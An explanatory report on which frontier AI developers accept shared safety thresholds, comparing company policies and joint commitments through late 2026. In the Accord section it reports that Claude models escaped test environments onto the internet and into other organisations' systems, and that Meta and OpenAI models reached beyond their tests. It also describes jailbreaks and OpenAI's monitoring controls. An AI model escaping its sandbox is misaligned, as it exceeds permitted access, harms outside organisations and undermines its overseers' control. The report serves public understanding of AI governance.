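# Which frontier AI developers will accept shared safety thresholds, and why

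## What is a shared safety threshold, and how can developers commit to one?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models among the most capable of the day. The usual examples are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a British government definition, under which a general-purpose model counts as "frontier" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The bar therefore rises as models improve, and the group of frontier developers can change.

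Since late 2023, many of these companies have published frontier safety policies. In these policies, a developer names abilities that would make one of its models dangerous and describes what it will do when a model comes close to having them. Each such level of ability is called a capability threshold. The standard example is the ability to give substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer responds with safeguards, such as filtering misuse, delaying a release, or guarding the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model, which a thief could run as a copy). A threshold is shared when several developers define it in the same way and respond to it with equivalent safeguards.

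One reason to share thresholds is that safeguards take time and money, and a company that holds back a model alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. The public also gains less from one company's safeguards if a rival releases the same ability without them. Google wrote in its policy that the social value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied", a line that appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

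The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It invited other companies to join if they built frontier models, cared about their safety, and would share research and take part in common projects (Campus Technology, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and an information-sharing agreement followed in March 2025, according to the Forum's own list of milestones. Much of the Forum's output is shared vocabulary and methods. For example, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, from late 2026, contains a scale for rating jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions, by how much they unlock and how easily attackers could find and use them. The scale helps companies compare problems but doesn't oblige any member to stop at a given point.

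### What a threshold can measure

Compute thresholds are based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ of these operations to train counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer takes on stricter duties. A developer can calculate the number before there is a finished model to test. But compute is a poor guide to danger. Better data, model optimisation and new architectures can all raise capability without more compute, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds adds that compute thresholds can also overwhelm evaluators with large models that turn out to be harmless. Both works treat compute as little more than a first filter.

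Risk thresholds directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have used them for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. An AI developer's equivalent would limit how much a model may increase the probability that, for example, a terrorist acquires a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues think this is the right thing to measure in principle, but that nobody can yet measure it reliably. AI developers mostly rely on expert guesses because they lack the accident data and well-understood failures that aviation regulators can work from. A company that must keep its own estimate under a limit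 also has an incentive to estimate low.

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, which is more closely tied to harm than the size of its training run and easier to test than a probability of catastrophe. Most developers chose them for these reasons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. Their weakness is that they leave out how people will use the model once it is on sale.

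Outcome thresholds, which Meta uses, are meant to fix this. The developer starts with a catastrophe, lists the steps someone might take to cause it, and asks whether the model would uniquely enable those steps. However, it is hard to write realistic scenarios, and even harder to test them.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers combine two of these measures by deciding how much risk is tolerable, using that to set capability thresholds, and then making decisions mainly by capability. In 2024 they found that companies did not appear to have decided how much risk was tolerable, so it was unclear whether the capability thresholds in use kept risk to an acceptable level, or to any particular level.

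### A biological-weapons threshold, step by step

Most of these policies share a form that Karnofsky (2024) described in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. The paper is the clearest explanation of the mechanism, but Karnofsky is not neutral. He helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

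His example starts with a "tripwire", a model that can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In his notes, he roughly defines this as a better than 10 percent chance for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

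To find out whether a model is near the tripwire, researchers would ideally give some ordinary people the model, equipment and time, give a control group everything except the model, and count who produced a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but a weaker version replaces the weapon with a harmless pathogen that poses similar laboratory problems. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat, to learn which steps defeat novices, and build quick tests from the transcripts. The cheapest tests are written questions about biology and chemistry. Answering them is much easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails is probably not dangerous, but passing is only weak evidence of danger.

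Anthropic (2026) ran into this problem. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It responded by acting as though its models might have crossed the line, and switched on its stricter safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. Karnofsky had recommended a buffer of this kind, with the duties starting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. This approach works for one cautious company but is less useful for persuading a rival, and Anthropic admits that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

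The safeguards themselves are fairly concrete. In an October 2024 entry in the running log of its policy, Anthropic described a plan with four layers against misuse:

- access controls, with looser settings only for partners it has vetted;
- classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that scan questions and answers as they pass;
- slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards;
- a rapid response when someone finds a new jailbreak.

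Against theft, the plan included temporary access to the weights, with more than one person's approval.

Some developers have committed to holding back a model that crosses a safety threshold until the required safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches its "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model past the threshold only with the required safeguards in place.

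The developer decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three of its new models as High in biology and judged their safeguards good enough for release. SecureBio, an outside group, tested the largest of the three before launch. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66 percent of high-risk biological prompts, compared with more than 90 percent for the best performers, and correctly handled 99 percent of safe prompts. Customers may have received a stricter version than the one tested, and a refusal score is only one piece of evidence about safeguards. But a reader of the two documents can't tell from the word "sufficiently" whether 66 percent would have been a pass.

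Karnofsky sees a political advantage in if-then commitments, which people can sign whether they expect dangerous models next year or never. Those who expect never to see them foresee only having to run some tests. A company's signature is therefore weak evidence of what it expects or what it would sacrifice to stay within limits. Any sacrifice comes later, when a model approaches the threshold and a release date is at stake.

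### From separate promises to law

Developers can commit to one another more or less tightly, and what they give up varies accordingly. The loosest arrangement is a set of separate but similar policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety reports that by May 2025 all six Forum members had written some variation on one biological threshold, a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The members had not agreed on how much help is "significant", so each judged for itself.

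A developer with its own policy pays for its own safeguards and bears its own delays. So far that has been affordable. Anthropic describes the cost of its biological safeguards as reasonable, though it doubts that this will last. The highest security standard for model weights in a scheme from the research institute RAND is "currently not possible", and a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. A developer with its own policy is also free to rewrite it. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. In the February 2026 rewrite, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists the existing chemical and biological protections among the things Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do.

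Developers can also commit publicly by signing a common text. Examples are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026, which Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A signatory risks embarrassment if it does not do what it promised, and critics can hold every signatory to the same wording. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds, but each was free to choose its own, so the commitments did not create a shared threshold.

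A conditional commitment is a developer's promise that depends on what named rivals, or enough of them, do. Karnofsky suggested an "escape clause" that releases a developer from its commitment if someone who ignores the rules is close to building a more capable model. The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic policies that the Frontier Model Forum surveyed in 2025 all had similar clauses. A developer can also offer to stop at a threshold once its main competitors agree to do the same. This offer requires almost nothing of the developer while the others refuse. Once they accept, the developer has to stop at the threshold, and it needs some way to check whether the others are stopping too.

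*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes such a scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. The other developers are notified and pause related work. Researchers then analyse the capability and put precautions in place, and the paused work resumes only when it meets set safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions of the scheme. In the first, pausing is voluntary and public pressure is the only enforcement. In the second, developers agree among themselves on the conditions for a pause. In the third, a single auditor tests every participant's models, and all participants pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

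A company with only its own policy loses time to its rivals when it finds something dangerous, which gives it a reason not to look very hard. Coordinated pausing reduces this disincentive because its rivals must pause too. The arrangement is awkward for developers who are behind, since they must stop work over an ability that their own models may not have. Alaga and Schuett judged the idea promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, especially competition law.

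A contract or an industry body's rules would leave less to each company's judgement. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported hopes of a launch by the end of the year or in early 2027. The body is modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Members would have to open their work to auditors and report their failures. The companies had not set out the body's enforcement powers. It is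 therefore unknown whether members would also face penalties, and without them the body would be closer to another signed text.

Breaking a law has more serious consequences for a developer than breaking any other kind of commitment. Law may also be the least burdensome arrangement for a developer worried about rivals, since it applies to competitors in the same jurisdiction. Karnofsky expected voluntary promises to lead to formal standards and then to regulation, and did not expect promises alone to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet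 reached. In both cases, the developer still sets its own thresholds.

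## Which developers have signed common commitments so far?

Since 2023, AI developers have signed four shared safety documents: commitments to the White House, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all four. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) each signed three.

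| Developer | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code, safety chapter, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes (September) | Yes (joined later) | No | Yes |
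| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral (France) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhipu AI (China) | No | Yes | No | No |
| MiniMax, 01.AI (China) | No | Yes (joined later) | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot (China) | No | No | No | No |
| *Capability limit in the text* | *None* | *Each developer sets its own* | *Each developer sets its own* | *None reported* |

The EU column follows the list that the European Commission published in August 2025.

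A "No" in the table does not always mean the developer refused to sign. xAI had announced its existence only nine days before the first White House commitments. The US government arranged both White House texts, mainly with American companies, so the absence of Mistral and the Chinese developers is little evidence of what they would accept. Meta's absence from the EU Code is stronger evidence, because the company publicly declined to sign. So is the absence of Microsoft and Amazon from the 2026 Accord, because both attended the White House meeting and left without signing.

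The bottom row matters most for shared thresholds. Most of what these companies have signed covers process, such as testing the model, reporting incidents, hiring an auditor and informing the board. A company can do all of this and still release any model it likes. The Seoul commitments and the EU Code go further, because signatories must not proceed when the risk is too high, but each developer decides what counts as too high. None of the texts is known to name an ability, such as coaching a novice through making a pathogen, that would require every signatory to stop.

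### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi. They promised to have staff and outsiders try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models, including help with biological weapons and hacking. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining promises were to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish each model's abilities and limits, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as disease and climate change.

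The companies limited most of these commitments to future models more powerful overall than those then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. All the signatories therefore shared a threshold, but it only determined which models they had to test. They made no promise about what they would do if a test went badly.

Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Many of their promises resembled the earlier ones, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, and were no more binding. Apple followed in July 2024. Several of these companies have never trained a model near the frontier. Palantir mostly sells data software, for instance, and Scale AI mostly supplied other developers with training data. A promise about the most powerful models requires almost nothing of such a company,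 so the number of signatories shows little about how much companies are willing to give up.

### Seoul: thresholds for everyone, chosen by each

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, were more demanding. According to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*, the signatories agreed to assess their models for severe risks, to set thresholds at which those risks become "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot mitigate those risks. They were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, but not all of them did.

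Sixteen companies signed at first. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Nvidia, the American coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, bringing the total to twenty. This is still the only one of the four texts with Chinese signatories. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make some of the strongest Chinese models, never joined, though Chinese companies have made separate promises in China.

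Under the Seoul text, a company that sets a threshold should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". It should explain how it chose the threshold, monitor how close its models are to it, and describe what it will do if a model reaches it. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model. Companies may withhold details if publishing them would increase the risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

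One signatory might call a model intolerable once it could help a science graduate make a dangerous pathogen, while another might do so only if the graduate could not get that help elsewhere. If a model gave only help that was available elsewhere, the first company could not release it but the second could, and both would have kept their promise.

Still, the Seoul commitments are the best evidence that a wide group of developers will accept the principle of stopping at a threshold. Companies that had not yet published a frontier safety policy, including Meta and xAI, promised there to write one. The promise was easier to make in 2024 than it would be now, because few people thought models then were near any such threshold.

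### The EU Code, which Meta refused

The EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary, but the AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether or not it signs the Code. Signing therefore adds less to a developer's duties than it may seem. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show this in some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission.

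The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies to developers of models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. They must examine four dangers in each model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each danger, they write down in advance how much risk they would accept, then test the model and go ahead only if the risk is within that limit, with a margin for error.

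Much of the chapter is about letting outsiders see this work. The developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The developer also has deadlines for reporting serious incidents. It has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, for example, and five days for a serious breach of its own security, such as the theft of a model's weights.

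The Commission's list in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and some small European firms. No Chinese company was on it, and neither was Nvidia.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act itself. But Meta had signed the Seoul commitments a year earlier, including the promise not to release a model whose risks it cannot contain, so its objection can't have been only to thresholds. The Code also required reports that a regulator would read, and it included two other chapters that Meta may have disliked even more.

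xAI signed the safety chapter alone. The company said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright rules an overreach. It must show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. For a study of safety thresholds, this "partial" signature is a full one, since xAI accepted the only chapter that deals with them. It also suggests that some resistance to safety agreements is really resistance to whatever else is in the package.

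### Early access for the US government

Some developers have also agreed to let the US government test their models before release. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to their major new models before and after release. The institute would study the models' abilities and risks with the companies and suggest improvements. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it made further early-access agreements in 2026.

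These agreements are missing from the table because each is between one company and the government, so no developer promises anything to its rivals. The 2024 agreements gave the institute no veto over a release. They could still be useful for shared thresholds, because one version of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme needs a single auditor for every participant, and a government centre that already has access to competing companies' models is an obvious candidate.

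### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the Accord, which Duball reported as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. President Trump also signed.

*AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, points out that the Accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind, not only machines far more capable than people (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This is the Trump administration's new name for AI, and Trump signed an order to replace the older term on the same day as the Accord, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

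The document is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems or gaining access that nobody intended.
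- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The part about hacking is a response to recent incidents at half of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests.

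Mascellino's account of the four layers includes no capability threshold. Suppose that, halfway through training, a new model from one of the six companies gives good advice on making a nerve agent. Under the first layer, the company's monitoring should detect this. The internal team and the external auditor should confirm that the monitoring works, and the board committee should make sure that somebody fixes the problem. But the company decides what counts as a fix. The Accord seems to allow it either to stop training or to add a filter and release the model on schedule.

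The auditor's task is narrow for the same reason. An auditor can find that a company's controls work as designed without judging whether the model is too dangerous to release, and the findings go to the company's own directors. The EU Code instead requires the developer to report to a regulator.

The six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and a common threshold could come out of those meetings. The Accord creates no legal duties for now, but it leaves open later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). Trump called it "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating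 ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei, who has called for slower AI development, was more guarded than Trump and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Meta's part in the Accord is surprising because the company had turned down the EU Code. According to an unnamed source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg began thinking about the pact at a White House state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he pitched the idea at the dinner, held for China's president Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. If the reports are right, Meta refused a detailed code backed by a regulator and, fourteen months later, wrote a short one with no regulator behind it. Meta may have become more worried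 about its models, or it may have hoped that a voluntary text would prevent a stricter one.

The list of signatories also doesn't separate people who are worried about AI from people who aren't. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, and Huang runs the company that sells it chips. Both could sign because nothing in the four layers would make either of them slow down or sell less. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out, but they had already signed the more demanding Seoul commitments and the EU Code, so their absence doesn't show that they reject safety commitments in general.

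### The deadlines

The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in early December 2026, after meeting the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have in place minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim" to have held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.

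These commitments are real in the sense that outsiders can soon see whether a company has hired an auditor. They are also fairly easy to meet, because hiring an auditor only takes a contract, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every December deadline without changing its plans for any model.

The January standards could be more demanding, depending on what the companies write. A minimum standard might be a procedure, such as having staff review the monitoring logs every week. It might also be a limit, such as letting nobody outside the company use a model with a certain ability until it has passed a certain test. But the standards are internal, so each of the six companies could set a different limit, as the Seoul signatories were free to do, unless they agree on one at their regular meetings.

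## How alike are the thresholds in developers' own policies, and do they bind if rivals ignore them?

The common texts let each developer choose its own limits, so the actual thresholds are in the companies' frontier safety policies. These policies cover much the same dangers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 edition) found that the most common were biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind covered all three at the time. Meta left out automated AI research. xAI covered weapons and cyberattack, and had a broad category for losing control of a model.

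Developers revise their policies at very different rates. Anthropic issued the ninth version of its policy, numbered 3.4, in July 2026, and its policy page still listed that version as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company was still using it to classify a new model in September 2026. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May on how its practices fit Californian and European law, but the older framework remained the foundation.

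| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | What the developer then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use a catastrophic weapon | No threshold | Could replace all its researchers and research engineers, or AI progress doubles in speed | Keeps at least its present weapons safeguards; for AI research, logs and checks all critical development work |
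| OpenAI ("High" level) | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known threats | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Is worth a mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher | Holds back release until safeguards suffice; for AI research, tightens security |
| Google DeepMind | Helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Reviews the case for safety before release; tightens security |
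| Meta | Would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, such as unskilled groups making known weapons | Would uniquely enable one, such as automated break-ins to well-protected company networks | No threshold | Stops development if it can't reduce a critical risk |
| Microsoft | Gives "meaningful uplift" to a science graduate making a known weapon | Gives significant help with highly disruptive attacks | Does expert-level work alone, including AI research | Reviews the model and reduces the risk before release |
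| Amazon | Coaches a non-expert through making and using a weapon | Lets a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable new flaws | Replaces human researchers in building frontier models | Applies safeguards before release |
| xAI | Answers 1 in 20 or more forbidden questions | Same limit | No threshold; a separate limit on lying | Holds back release until the rate falls |

The last five rows follow the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

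xAI's limit differs in kind from the others. It measures how often the finished product answers questions that it should refuse, so it tests the safeguard and not the underlying ability. A brilliant model with a good filter passes, while a mediocre one with a leaky filter fails. METR counted xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, which seems generous. If xAI and OpenAI agreed to "stop at the threshold", OpenAI would be promising to respond to what its model can do, and xAI to what its model lets slip.

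The companies' policies also differ on when to halt development. METR found that all seven had conditions for halting a release, but Amazon and xAI had none for halting development. Such conditions matter most for automated AI research and for models that misbehave, since both can do damage inside the company before release. Thieves can also steal an unreleased model.

### One pathogen, two answers

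The biological thresholds look the most alike, and most people would expect a shared threshold to come first in biology. But suppose a developer connects a new model to an automated laboratory. The model can't invent anything new, but it orders the materials, runs the equipment and produces a known, regulated pathogen, with no person involved after the first instruction.

Under OpenAI's policy, this model would be "Critical", the highest level. A model can qualify in two ways, one of which is completing the full cycle of making a "regulated or novel" biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI would therefore need safeguards during development as well as before release.

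Anthropic's upper biological threshold covers only novel weapons capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. To reach it, a model must be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists who could otherwise design such a weapon, when used by a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Because the pathogen in the example is a known one, the model falls under Anthropic's lower threshold, for which the company already maintains filters and security measures. The same model would therefore trigger OpenAI's most demanding requirements but might require nothing new under Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic would be free to do more.

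The lower thresholds also differ, though by less. OpenAI's "High" level concerns helping a novice create a known threat. Anthropic's equivalent concerns helping someone both make or obtain a weapon and deploy it, with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that could teach a graduate to produce a dangerous toxin, but gave no useful help with spreading it, would probably reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

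A bigger problem is that companies compare their models with different baselines. Three use fixed baselines: OpenAI measures the help a novice gets against the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, compares with the best AI models of 2023. Meta and Amazon use baselines that change whenever someone else releases something. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and Amazon looks for help beyond what other public research and tools provide.

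Suppose a rival publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, that helps novices make a pathogen. A month later, Meta finishes a model that helps them equally well. Meta's model would be over the threshold if measured against a 2021 baseline, but it may not be under Meta's own test, because a would-be attacker could use the rival's model instead. A moving baseline therefore has the same effect as a clause on rivals, but nobody has to invoke it or tell the public. A sensible argument for it is that withholding help that is free elsewhere protects few people. But if every developer measured this way, one careless release would raise the threshold for all of them.

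Two companies could adopt identically worded thresholds and still reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models, because their experts might disagree about whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model had reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. Outside reviewers agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached the novel-weapons threshold, but *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises the judgement for depending "inordinately" on slow, subjective evaluations by a small number of experts. The reviewers were also highly concerned that Anthropic had not asked third parties for a preliminary assessment.

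### Cyberattack: a threshold at one company and none at another

The clearest test of any of these thresholds so far concerned cyberattacks. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

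*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The company had to decide while the model was already in training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also moved work on Astra into more isolated computer systems, pausing many jobs until the move was complete. Automated monitors had to watch every use of Astra with tools. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity.

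The monitoring alone took about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models used. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security standards. It was responding partly to the threshold and partly to a security incident that involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Still, OpenAI slowed down at its own threshold while its rivals had no obligation to do the same.

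Anthropic's current policy has no cyberattack threshold. METR listed cyber operations among the dangers that the 2025 version covered, but the table of thresholds in version 3.4 covers only known and novel weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. An Anthropic model with Astra's abilities would therefore cross no cyber threshold in that table, and OpenAI could not ask Anthropic to stop at one. Anthropic might still act on the danger, since it reserves the right to hold back any model and handles some legal requirements in a separate compliance framework.

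### Automated AI research: how fast is too fast?

Several developers treat the automation of their own research as a threshold because it could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same (recursive self-improvement), a company's models might go from modest to extreme biological ability before anyone had prepared safeguards.

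Anthropic counts its threshold as reached if either of two things happens. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress could double in speed, probably because of automation, and look likely to accelerate further. The second case means two years of progress in one. If more computing power and better methods together normally multiply the effective scale of AI training by nine each year, that would require a gain of roughly 81-fold (nine times nine) in a single year.

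OpenAI's Critical level in the same area is about five times the 2024 pace of progress, sustained for several months, or an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. If AI tools tripled the pace of progress at both companies while people still did part of the work, Anthropic could be over its threshold, which has nearly the same name, while OpenAI was well short of its Critical level. OpenAI would probably have reached its "High" level much earlier, but that level mainly calls for better security.

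Anthropic has also had trouble saying what its threshold means. The first version of the 2026 text could be read as doubling the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the overall rate of progress. It revised the definition again in July. If progress would have slowed by half without AI tools, perhaps because other sources of improvement were running out, and the tools kept it level, AI would be doing a huge amount of the work but the threshold would not be reached. The company wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect an acceleration. A model's abilities alone therefore can't settle whether it is over the threshold, because someone also has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without it.

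In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. In November, the company announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, was criticising Anthropic at the time for racing towards AI that can build itself. The activated part may have concerned automated research, but this is only a guess. A limit on pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text, would replace some of the judgement involved in deciding whether a model has reached a threshold with a number.

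### What the policies allow when a rival goes ahead

A threshold that matters will at some point slow a developer down or reduce the developer's sales. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have escape clauses that cover a competitor operating without safeguards, but the terms differ.

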